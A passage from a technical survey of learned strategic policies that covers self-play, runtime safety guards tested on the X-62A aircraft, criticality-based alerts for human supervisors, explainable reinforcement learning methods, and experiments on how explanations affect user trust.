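The value of the game lies between the two bracketed terms, so each mixture's exploitability is at most 2ε. As regret shrinks, both mixtures approach equilibrium.

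Real training departs from this argument in two ways. First, the guarantee covers the mixture of all versions in the training history, but developers usually deploy a late version of the network. If self-play in rock-paper-scissors cycles through the three signs, the history may be an even mixture while the latest version always plays rock. Second, low regret requires comparing the policy with every alternative, whereas deep reinforcement learning adjusts the policy gradually, based on the games it plays. KataGo's self-play, for example, left it vulnerable to the ring attack.

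The argument also fails with more than two players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But suppose two of them secretly agree before each round to show the same randomly chosen side. The third player is still playing her equilibrium strategy and has no better one, but she differs from the other two half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round.

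When the players share an interest, self-play can produce policies that work only with copies of themselves. Suppose two companies separately train vehicles to pass each other on a narrow road. One company's vehicles learn to keep left and the other's learn to keep right. Each fleet has reached an equilibrium and never crashes in its own company's tests, but a vehicle from one company will collide head-on with a vehicle from the other.

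### Guards that override the policy

A runtime guard is a separate component that overrides any action that would break a stated limit. Engineers can often prove that the guard works without analysing the learned policy. One common design uses a control barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe.

Consider an aircraft that must stay above a floor. Let h be its height above the floor, and let the guard allow a descent rate of at most αh, where α is a constant. Since a descent is a negative rate of change in height, this limit means that

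dh/dt ≥ −αh

Multiplying h by e^(αt) gives a quantity whose rate of change is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the limit keeps from being negative. The quantity therefore never falls below its starting value h₀, so

h(t) ≥ h₀e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft that starts 1,000 m above the floor and always descends as fast as the guard allows would follow this path:

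| Time | Height above the floor | Permitted descent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 m | 100 m/s |
| 10 s | 368 m | 37 m/s |
| 23 s | 100 m | 10 m/s |
| 30 s | 50 m | 5 m/s |
| 60 s | 2.5 m | 0.25 m/s |

If a policy outputs a rate of 30 m/s, the guard leaves it unchanged at 1,000 m but reduces it to 10 m/s at 100 m.

The proof assumes that the aircraft can slow its descent as quickly as the limit tightens. At 1,000 m and 100 m/s, the permitted rate falls by 10 m/s every second, so the aircraft has to pull up with about 1 g more than in level flight. At 5,000 m it would be descending at 500 m/s and would need about 5 g more. Engineers must therefore choose limits that the aircraft can stay within.

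Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flight tests of a more elaborate guard, Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It calculates the smallest safety margin along that path, m, and blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

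command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β determines how early the guard intervenes. The backup has about 5% of the control when βm is 3 and full control when the margin m reaches zero.

The team flew the tests at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot pushed against limits on altitude, position and g-force, separately and in combination. In one altitude test, the guard kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break through both limits. In another, the pilot tried repeatedly for ten minutes to cross a virtual fence and a floor.

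Guardrails passed all 14 test points. The measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complex way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and in some tests it lost speed rapidly, which the guard had no rule to prevent. The proof applies only to a simplified model of the aircraft as a point mass in still air. If the 14 passes were independent trials, they alone would allow a failure rate of up to 19%, so confidence in the guard depends heavily on how closely that model matches the real aircraft. Singletary co-founded and runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety technology.

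No learned agent flew the aircraft in these tests, although such agents have flown it in other trials. The proof applies to almost any source of commands, but a learned agent could try millions of command sequences in a simulator and might find errors in the model that a pilot would miss. The limits in these tests also did not move. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft to future work, and an enemy pilot would be much harder to model than a floor or a fence.

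### Calling in a person at critical moments

A guard can also hand control to a human, but nobody can supervise every decision of a fast system. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the criticality of each moment, which is the expected loss of reward if the system takes n random actions in a row before returning to its policy. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the safety margin as the largest number of random actions the system can take while the chance of losing more than a chosen amount of reward stays below 5%.

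Calculating criticality directly takes many simulations, so engineers build a table of results in advance. During use, the software makes a quick estimate, such as the difference between the predicted returns of the best and worst actions, and looks up the margin in the table. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the Atari game Beamrider. With an obstacle approaching from the right, the software allowed for a loss of 326 points from four random actions, compared with 101 points with no immediate danger.

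For one Beamrider agent, Grushin and colleagues found that the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the losses. A supervisor who watched only those decisions might prevent about half of the losses, if she recognised each error in time and knew a better action. Woods and colleagues present case studies and leave trials with people to future work.

An opponent's attack may never trigger this alarm. Random actions are a poor model of mistakes that an opponent deliberately provokes, and the quick estimate relies on the system's own predictions. KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stayed high until the ring attack had almost succeeded, so a measure based on its predictions would probably have shown little at stake while KataGo could still save the ring.

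### When limits are enough

Guards can limit some kinds of harm, but a system that obeys them may still have a poor strategy. An aircraft that never takes off, for example, cannot break a minimum altitude, a boundary or a g-limit, but it is useless in a fight. An opponent may also be able to exploit the limits. An enemy pilot who knows the minimum altitude can escape below it. If a company's guard never allows its network defence to disconnect the payment server, an intruder has good reason to hide there.

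Enforced limits are enough when designers can name the serious harms in advance, the guard that enforces the limits can detect those harms early and switch to a safe action, and the owner can tolerate a poor strategy within the limits. For example, a shop that pays $6 for a product can block its pricing policy from charging less than $8. The policy may still lose customers or start a price war, but it cannot sell at a loss, and the owner can compare profits after a month and switch it off if they have fallen. She can also set a maximum price if she is worried about overcharging customers.

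In air combat, by contrast, the most serious harm is losing to the opponent. An altitude floor prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground, but no simple limit on height, speed or position can ensure that it won't be outmanoeuvred and shot down. In network defence, a guard can stop the system from shutting down a hospital's essential computers, but it can't ensure that the system notices an intruder. Guards are still valuable in both fields because they make trials safer, so engineers can collect evidence about the strategy that the proofs do not supply.

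## Tests of methods that explain learned strategies

Guards and proofs limit what a policy can do, but they don't explain why it acts as it does. Andrulis and colleagues want explanations to include future projections (E1), hypothetical scenarios (E2), risk (E3) and uncertainty (E4). Most available methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate program analyses the policy after training. An expert may not notice when such an explanation is wrong, because a false account of a good move can sound as sensible as a true one. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the factors it identifies as important and checking whether the policy's behaviour changes accordingly.

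### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an input according to how much it affects the output. In a common version, the software blurs one patch of a video-game screen or removes one piece from a board, runs the network again and measures how much the action probabilities or the predicted return change. It repeats this for every patch or piece and displays the results as a heat map over the original picture.

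Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing systems. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty of these tried to explain what the system had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that a system had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

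Atrey and colleagues then tested three such accounts on Atari games, using software that let them alter the game itself instead of blurring pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map was bright at such a gap, which fitted a popular belief that these systems learn to aim at gaps. If that were true, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew brighter when they moved them right, so its brightness depended heavily on location.

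Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, did not support the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached. When the team moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency stayed between -0.07 and 0.07.

The third test also used Amidar, where the map often highlighted the displayed score. The team reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The system then earned less, usually because it died early, so it had been relying on the score, which should not affect play. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same across these changes, even though some harmed performance far more than others. The map had therefore identified a real dependence without showing how much it mattered. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

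Part of the problem is that removing an important piece changes the value of every move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to highlight only what matters to the chosen move. The software first converts the predicted values of all moves into shares that add up to 1. Let Δp be the fall in the chosen move's share when the software removes a piece, and let D measure how much the removal reshuffles the other moves among themselves. The piece's saliency is then

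S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose that removing a bishop cuts the chosen move's share from 0.6 to 0.2, so Δp is 0.4. If the other moves keep the same standing relative to one another, D is 0 and the bishop scores 0.57. If D is 3, the bishop scores only 0.31, because it evidently matters to much more than this move.

Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores had an AUC of 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen marked piece would outrank a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time. Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles to 40 skilled players, with or without a map of the winning move.

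| Map shown to the player | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 78 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 s |
| Older method: any change in policy or predicted return | 40.84% | 71 s |
| Older method: change in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102 s |

The paper's text contradicts these figures by describing the last method as marginally better than no map. If the figures are right, a poor map is worse than none. Neither test shows that SARFA describes the program's reasoning correctly. The first measures agreement with human experts about the right move, and in the second, a good map serves as a hint. The program was also Stockfish, a chess engine that then combined search with hand-written rules for judging positions, although Puri and colleagues include examples from learned Go and chess programs.

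### Simpler substitute models

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the network and then read the simple model. The training data are situations paired with the network's actions. A decision tree is a popular choice because it consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the enemy within 5 km?", that lead to an action.

A tree trained only on situations the network gets into may choose badly after its first mistake, because the mistake can lead to situations it hasn't seen. VIPER, a well-known method, therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and adds these answers to the training data. It gives more weight to situations in which the network's value estimates suggest that a wrong action would lead to a much worse outcome. Engineers can deploy the tree itself and verify its behaviour, in which case it doesn't matter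 whether it still matches the network. If they deploy the network and keep the tree as an explanation, every mismatch is an error in the explanation. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, object that a tree deep enough to match a network's performance is too large to be a useful explanation.

*Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) measured how well decision trees describe a system that faces an opponent. On an eight-by-eight grid, the system had to reach a goal and, if possible, collect three fuel pods while an adversary chased it. The researchers computed 132 features of each situation, mostly positions and distances, and trained one tree to predict whether an episode would succeed and another to predict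 what the system would try to do next. The trees produced readable rules, for example that when the goal is closer than the fuel pod nearest to it, the system heads straight for the goal.

| What the tree predicts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the episode | 86.92% | 65.86% |
| Which of seven local strategies the system is following | 78.36% | 43.62% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. For success and failure, the two accuracies must add up to 131.72%. At least one must be as high as the overall accuracy of 86.92%, so the other is at most 44.8%. The tree therefore missed more than half the cases of the rarer outcome. If that outcome was failure, as one would expect of a trained system, the tree was worse at predicting failures, which users most need to know about.

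### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition is the method behind the Tsukuba team's explanations of cautious policies, with a separate value estimate for each component of the reward. The system chooses the action with the highest total. In air combat, a user might see these estimates side by side:

| Action | Hitting the enemy | Staying safe | Saving fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 60 | −50 | −5 | 5 |
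| Turn away | 20 | −5 | −3 | 12 |

The system turns away because the predicted gains of 45 points in safety and 2 in fuel outweigh the predicted loss of 40 in hits. The system used these numbers to choose the action, whereas a saliency map or decision tree only approximates the network from outside.

The numbers are still predictions, and errors in them can cancel out. If the system overrates the safety of turning away by 20 points and underrates its chance of a hit by the same amount, the total is correct but the explanation is wrong. Testers can detect this by starting many simulated fights from the same situation, having the system turn away and recording the actual reward from each component. The method cannot help when the system is rewarded only for winning, because there is nothing to decompose.

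### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the situation that would have led to a different action, such as "with more fuel, the system would have chased". An engineer can easily check it by running the policy in the altered situation. Choosing the alteration is harder, because many changes may have the same effect and some are impossible. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces can produce positions that could never occur, and a network's response to such a position may have little bearing on real play.

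A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with one that the user expected. It requires predicting what would have followed the expected action, including how the opponent would have responded. A simulator can show how a simulated opponent would respond, but a real opponent may respond differently. Saldiran and colleagues note that explanations based on cause and effect are particularly difficult in air combat, where each party follows its own policy.

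### Summaries of telling episodes

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Saldiran and colleagues review, selects a few short clips for users who cannot watch thousands of episodes. The clips are taken from around the situations with the widest gap between the predicted returns of the best and worst actions. This gap can also serve as a quick estimate of criticality.

Saldiran and colleagues object that the clips can only show situations that arose in the recorded runs, so they are anecdotal and may not represent the whole policy. The method also uses the system's own predictions to choose clips, so it has the same weakness as the criticality alarm and would probably have left out the moves at which KataGo could still have escaped the ring attack. A summary of lost games would have included the capture, but only after somebody had found the attack.

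### Probes inside chess networks

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether AlphaZero had developed human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. They ran the network on a large set of positions and used existing chess software to calculate concepts such as king safety for each one. They then fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict each concept. For many concepts, the probes predicted better from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed relevant information, although the match with human concepts was incomplete.

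The team repeated this at every layer and at many stages of training to trace when each concept appeared. Early in training, AlphaZero's value estimates depended mainly on material, the number and strength of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later, and a second training run developed in a very similar way. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted concepts that human games lack, and four grandmasters studied them.

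McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure correlation, so a probe can find information that has no effect on the network's moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues therefore combined probes with interventions. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, with its tree search switched off. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. When Leela was about to make its first move, a probe could predict the destination square of its second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

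To test whether Leela used this information, they altered each puzzle slightly, ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for one square from the altered version into the original. Doing this for the square where the second move would land could typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would have cut it only to about 37%. Leela was therefore using information about a later move to choose its current one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

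Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined its failures. They passed the activity after each of the network's 15 layers directly to its output stage to see which move it would have made at that point. In many failed puzzles, the network would have made the correct move after an earlier layer, but a later layer replaced it. They call these forgotten puzzles. In a set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

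The look-ahead seemed to work normally in a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In 97% of them, Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. To test whether the late layers' preference for safe play caused the errors, the team adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

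This result complicates the use of probes for future projections (E1). A probe might correctly detect a winning sequence inside the network and lead a user to expect the network to play it, but the late layers could still favor a different move. The full engine finds the discarded moves if it has enough time to search, so the weakness matters most when time is short.

### Three explanations of one sacrifice

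A sacrifice is a good test case because a user is likely to mistake it for a blunder. In one of Puri and colleagues' positions, White's queen captures a pawn on h7, and Black's king has to take the queen. White's rook then moves to h5 and gives checkmate, because White's bishop guards g6, where the king could otherwise escape.

SARFA's map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. A strong player could probably work out the rest from those three pieces. The map does not show the order of the moves or that Black has to take the queen. It also cannot mark h5 or g6, because the method works by removing pieces and both squares are empty. A program that wrongly expected checkmate could produce the same map, so the map is not evidence that the sacrifice works.

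A decision tree might miss the sacrifice. Suppose engineers train one on 10,000 positions, ten of which contain a queen sacrifice. A tree that never gives up the queen for a pawn could match the policy in 9,990 positions, or 99.9%, and still be wrong about every sacrifice. The engineers could add a feature for whether the bishop guards the king's escape square, but they would need to know in advance that it mattered.

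To create a counterfactual, an engineer could remove the bishop. The king could then escape to g6, so a sound program should keep its queen. If it does, the user learns that the sacrifice depends on the bishop, but she still has to work out why unless the software also shows her the line of play. If the program gives up its queen anyway, the engineer has found a fault.

None of the three would be enough for a pilot whose system gives up height now for a better position later. Black has only one legal reply to the queen sacrifice, but an enemy pilot could respond to a dive in many ways. The pilot needs to know which replies would make the dive a mistake and how likely they are.

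### Explanations of simulated air combat

In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated jet to reach and shoot a target while fighting or avoiding one enemy. The jet could hold its course, turn left or right, speed up, slow down or shoot. It succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test episodes. To explain its choices, the team made a grid comparing the average reward for each chosen action with the average reward the jet would have received for each alternative. When the jet chose to shoot, shooting brought a higher average reward than the alternatives. Slowing down brought low rewards, which the team attributes to the jet becoming an easier target.

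These averages, like a policy's average score across weather conditions, can hide the cases an opponent would look for. The grid also does not explain the 175 failures. Kar and colleagues do not say whether the grid's figures cover a single step or the rest of the episode, and if they cover a single step, any sacrifice of immediate reward for a later gain will look like a mistake. Kar and colleagues report no test of the explanations' accuracy and no trial with users.

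The reward formula is in some ways more informative than the grid. The jet loses 25 points for every unit of distance it moves away from the target and gains only 10 for every unit it moves closer, so it loses a net 15 points for every unit it retreats and then regains. A designer who reads the formula can predict that the jet may avoid retreating even when retreating would be wise, and can test for that.

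Saldiran and colleagues made their combat system easier to explain by reducing the fight from three dimensions to two, using a small set of actions and splitting the reward into components that a pilot would recognise. They grouped similar relative positions of the two aircraft into tactical regions and summarised which components dominated in each. Their earlier system had fought a copy of itself from symmetrical starting positions and performed inconsistently across regions. Regional summaries can show designers where a system's priorities look wrong, but an explanation of the simplified system may not apply to one that flies in three dimensions.

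Explanations become harder when several aircraft learn to fight together. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. One aircraft may fly towards the enemy only to draw fire away from another, and a map of its own inputs might not show this purpose. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that existing techniques mostly focus on single agents and are inadequate for multi-agent settings. It proposes PEIM, which displays each agent's recent decisions with the features that influenced them. This history can show how a situation arose, but a commander also needs to know what the agents are likely to do next.

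Aerospace engineers have also combined explanations with testing. *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, an article in an aerospace engineering journal, builds on a 2022 conference paper that proposed this combination for high-speed aerospace vehicles. If a policy fails in some simulated flights, engineers may be able to use an explanation to choose which input to vary next, then run more flights to check whether that input contributes to the failures.

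### How the methods compare

Each family of methods in the table is judged on the four demands and on a harder test: whether it would have exposed a serious flaw before an opponent did.

| Method | Future projections (E1) | Hypothetical scenarios (E2) | Risk (E3) | Uncertainty (E4) | Would it expose a serious flaw first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No | Only the effect of removing or blurring one item | No | No | Sometimes, if testers then change the highlighted item |
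| Substitute trees | No | Partly: the user can follow another branch | Partly: a tree can predict failure, but may miss rare cases | No | Unlikely if the flaw is rare |
| Reward decomposition | No: it gives expected totals without the events behind them | Partly: it compares actions | Partly: it gives the average penalty but not the worst case | No | Only if a component looks wrong or fails a check |
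| Counterfactual and contrastive explanations | Partly, with a simulator | Yes | Partly, with many simulated runs | No | Only if someone asks about the right change |
| Episode summaries | Partly: they show how past episodes continued | No | Partly: they show failures that have occurred | No | Only if the flaw has already appeared in a recorded episode |
| Concept and look-ahead probes | Partly: they can reveal a planned move | No | No | No | Partly: they traced Leela's missed sacrifices to its late layers |

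None of the families warns users when the current situation is unlike those in training (E4). Designers can get such a warning by training several models separately and measuring how much their outputs differ. Acharya and colleagues used such a group of models to predict what would happen on their grid, but their trees do not include the differences between the models' predictions. Models trained by the same method can also share a weakness, as the Go programs did with the ring attack, and their outputs would then match but be wrong.

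Defenders of these methods can reply that an incomplete explanation can still help developers find faults. The Amidar map was too crude to explain the system's behaviour, but it drew attention to the displayed score, and a simple experiment then confirmed that the system depended on it. A fighter policy that relied on an equally irrelevant signal could lose aircraft once an enemy learned to manipulate that signal. Developers can also tolerate explanations that are often wrong, because each wrong one wastes only an experiment, whereas a pilot who acts on a wrong explanation in combat could be killed.

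This reply is convincing for development, where someone can check each lead. It is a much weaker reason for a user to trust the finished system, because the user usually sees the explanation without the check. Developers also need a way to recognise faults. Sandmann and colleagues knew that Leela had gone wrong because every puzzle came with a solution, and counting failures by type would already have shown that it did poorly on sacrifices. Their analysis of the network added a cause and a possible repair. An air force has no comparable set of solutions for combat manoeuvres, so its developers would have to find failures another way, for example by training an opponent against the system, before they could use these methods to explain those failures.

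## Experiments on how people trust and learn from these systems

An accurate explanation of a policy can still make its users worse at deciding when to follow it. Researchers can tell whether an explanation has this effect only by experimenting with people, and their results depend on what they measure. Many measure how much people trust a system, but fewer check whether people follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, which matters more to someone who has to act on its advice.

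### How researchers measure trust

Most studies use questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree that a system is, for example, reliable or predictable. A questionnaire at the end of a task misses changes in trust during the task. Scielzo and Lin (2025) therefore put a five-point trust scale on a tablet in an F-16 simulator for *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. It blinked if 45 seconds passed without a new rating.

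Researchers can also estimate trust from what people do. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which people directed simulated drones to look for tornado survivors and received recommended routes. Accepting a route without reading it counted as high trust, checking it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it as very low trust. In an aircraft, researchers can count how often the pilot takes over from the automation. But these methods measure reliance, which can differ from trust.

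Eye trackers don't interrupt the task, but gaze is an ambiguous sign of trust. Gibbs and colleagues expected people with more trust to look longer at the important parts of the screen. Taylor's (2022) presentation on autonomous dogfighting, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, instead lists attention to other tasks among the behaviours that could reveal a pilot's trust. Both may be right for their own displays, so researchers have to check gaze against another measure in every new cockpit.

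Heart rate has been less informative. Scielzo and Lin lost much of their sensor data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal. They found a statistically significant difference between pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of learning whether a decision had been correct and their heart rates at other times. But the difference was only about 7% of the standard deviation, far too small to show how much a pilot trusts the system at a given moment.

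None of these measures alone shows whether the trust is justified. Taylor uses a definition by Okamura and Yamada that compares the system's chance of success (P_auto), the user's chance if she does the task herself (P_man), and the user's estimate of the system's chance (P_trust).

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights herself and believes the system would win 70%. She over-trusts it if it would really win only 50%. This definition counts only mistakes that put the wrong party in control. If the system would really win 65% and she believes it would win 95%, she does not over-trust it by this definition, because she is right to let it fly. But she may leave it in control against a new opponent who cuts its chances to 50%.

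### How more trust can mean worse judgement

Suppose a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Each decision has two options, so a user who rejects wrong advice chooses correctly. The table compares the user's decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Follows wrong advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
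| Difference between the two rates | 25 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Follows advice overall | 70 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Makes the correct decision | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The user now relies on the system much more, but she has almost lost the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A researcher who counted correct decisions would report an improvement from 70 to 78, but the user would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation without reading the explanations.

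An opponent can turn this improvement into a loss. Suppose the opponent steers events so that the system is right in only 40 of 100 cases, and the user follows right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. The user then makes 60 correct decisions without explanations and 44 with them. At these rates, explanations help only when the system is right more than two-thirds of the time.

### User studies of explanations

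Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations of systems that play the Atari game Amidar. Observers could easily overrate such a system because it seemed to hide from enemies and wait for them to pass. It played significantly worse on average when the researchers removed a single enemy.

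The team's display plotted the error in the system's predicted return against the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in training. It also showed how well the system would do if someone changed the board or moved the player. The display addressed two things that Andrulis and colleagues say explanations should cover, hypothetical scenarios (E2) and uncertainty (E4). However, the software had to play the episode to its end to calculate the prediction error, so the display as tested could not have guided a live decision.

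In a study by Druce and colleagues, eighteen people watched three agents play, some with explanations and some with only the video. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without. Druce and colleagues call this increase significant in their summary, but their test gives p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

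User acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02. But to measure acceptance, participants answered questions about whether the interface was useful and easy to use, so the scores mainly show that people preferred the explanation display to a plain video. The explanation group had also received about 15 minutes of training, while the others had received less than five. Participants then looked at 36 still images and predicted how well each agent would do. This task came closest to testing calibration, and the explanations helped only slightly. The trust questionnaire measured only how much participants trusted the agent, and a good explanation might well have lowered that trust because the agent was so fragile.

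Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) measured understanding instead of trust in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 students with no background in AI and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with a saliency map, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted, both, or neither.

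At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Those who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. The reward bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for hitting friendly forces even when it was attacking an enemy. It did this because it had sometimes hit friends at random while exploring during training. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

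Better descriptions of the agent did not consistently lead to better predictions of its choices. When the agent made a choice people found counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, every group could do worse than random guessing. At three other decisions, the participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some participants tried to account for everything on the screen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. These students had at least eight minutes for each decision, whereas a pilot would have seconds.

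The largest of these experiments, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people respond differently to right and wrong advice. The paper first describes a problem with earlier studies, in which the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better to follow it every time.

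Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. They gave each of 1,626 people one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on just showing the AI's confidence. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

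In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting words that supported each possible answer reduced this over-reliance, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. These experiments did not use a reinforcement learning system, and nobody was trying to mislead the AI. Participants could also read the review or question and judge the answer for themselves. People who cannot judge a superhuman move have less basis for questioning a persuasive explanation of it.

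Persuasiveness may be part of the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites an experiment in which people faced with wrong predictions did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. It recommends making users question the advice, for instance by asking why it might be wrong. In a strategic setting, users could naturally ask what the opponent could do to make the advice fail.

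*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether 100 people could use explanations to identify the goal of a reinforcement learning system playing Pac-Man. People's ratings of their own understanding and of how easy the task was had little or no relation to their accuracy. The explanations also led them to overestimate how well they could identify the goal. The study did not test whether their trust in the system was well calibrated.

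That result casts doubt on evidence from ratings alone. *CausalXRL* (2026) infers strong trust from high average agreement with three statements, including an average of 4.00 for feeling able to anticipate the agents' next moves. These ratings measure only the level of trust. The published averages all match multiples of one-eighth after rounding, so the panel may have had only eight people.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see either explanations of an agent's failures or no explanations. The researchers hypothesised that explanations would help people recognise the causes of failure and increase their trust, and they again measured the level of trust. These two aims can conflict, because someone who understands why a system fails may have good reason to trust it less.

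*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a better design, although it studies skin lesion classification. Each participant judges 15 cases and estimates the quality of each prediction, and the researchers compare these judgements with the system's actual performance. They pay a bonus for accurate estimates, so participants gain nothing by simply expressing more trust. Researchers could test people's trust in a learned strategy the same way, drawing some cases from games it lost to an adversarial policy.

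### Pilots and autonomous aircraft

Pilots have more reason than online volunteers to take a system's failures seriously. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, assessed pilots' trust in an AI pilot during Air Combat Evolution, its programme on autonomous dogfighting. According to Scielzo and Lin, it did this using eye tracking and records of how the pilots interacted with the AI pilot's interface.

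Taylor describes a display for a pilot whose aircraft fights autonomously while she does other work. It shows the system's assessment of whether the aircraft is on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, warns of hard turns, and estimates the chance of winning within 30 seconds. In a virtual-reality cockpit, pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and an unreliable figure would be useless. The system reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to change more slowly for a pilot to follow it. These early findings are pilots' opinions of the display and do not show that it improved calibration.

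Showing people a system's confidence can help them calibrate their trust in it. Taylor cites a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which a continually updated confidence display improved calibration more than a figure for the system's overall reliability. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a survey of 196 people who, on average, clearly placed more trust in whichever of two systems had the better stated percentages. But the survey measured how much people trusted the systems, not how well calibrated that trust was. A display also helps only if its numbers are right, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, for example, was badly wrong during the ring attack.

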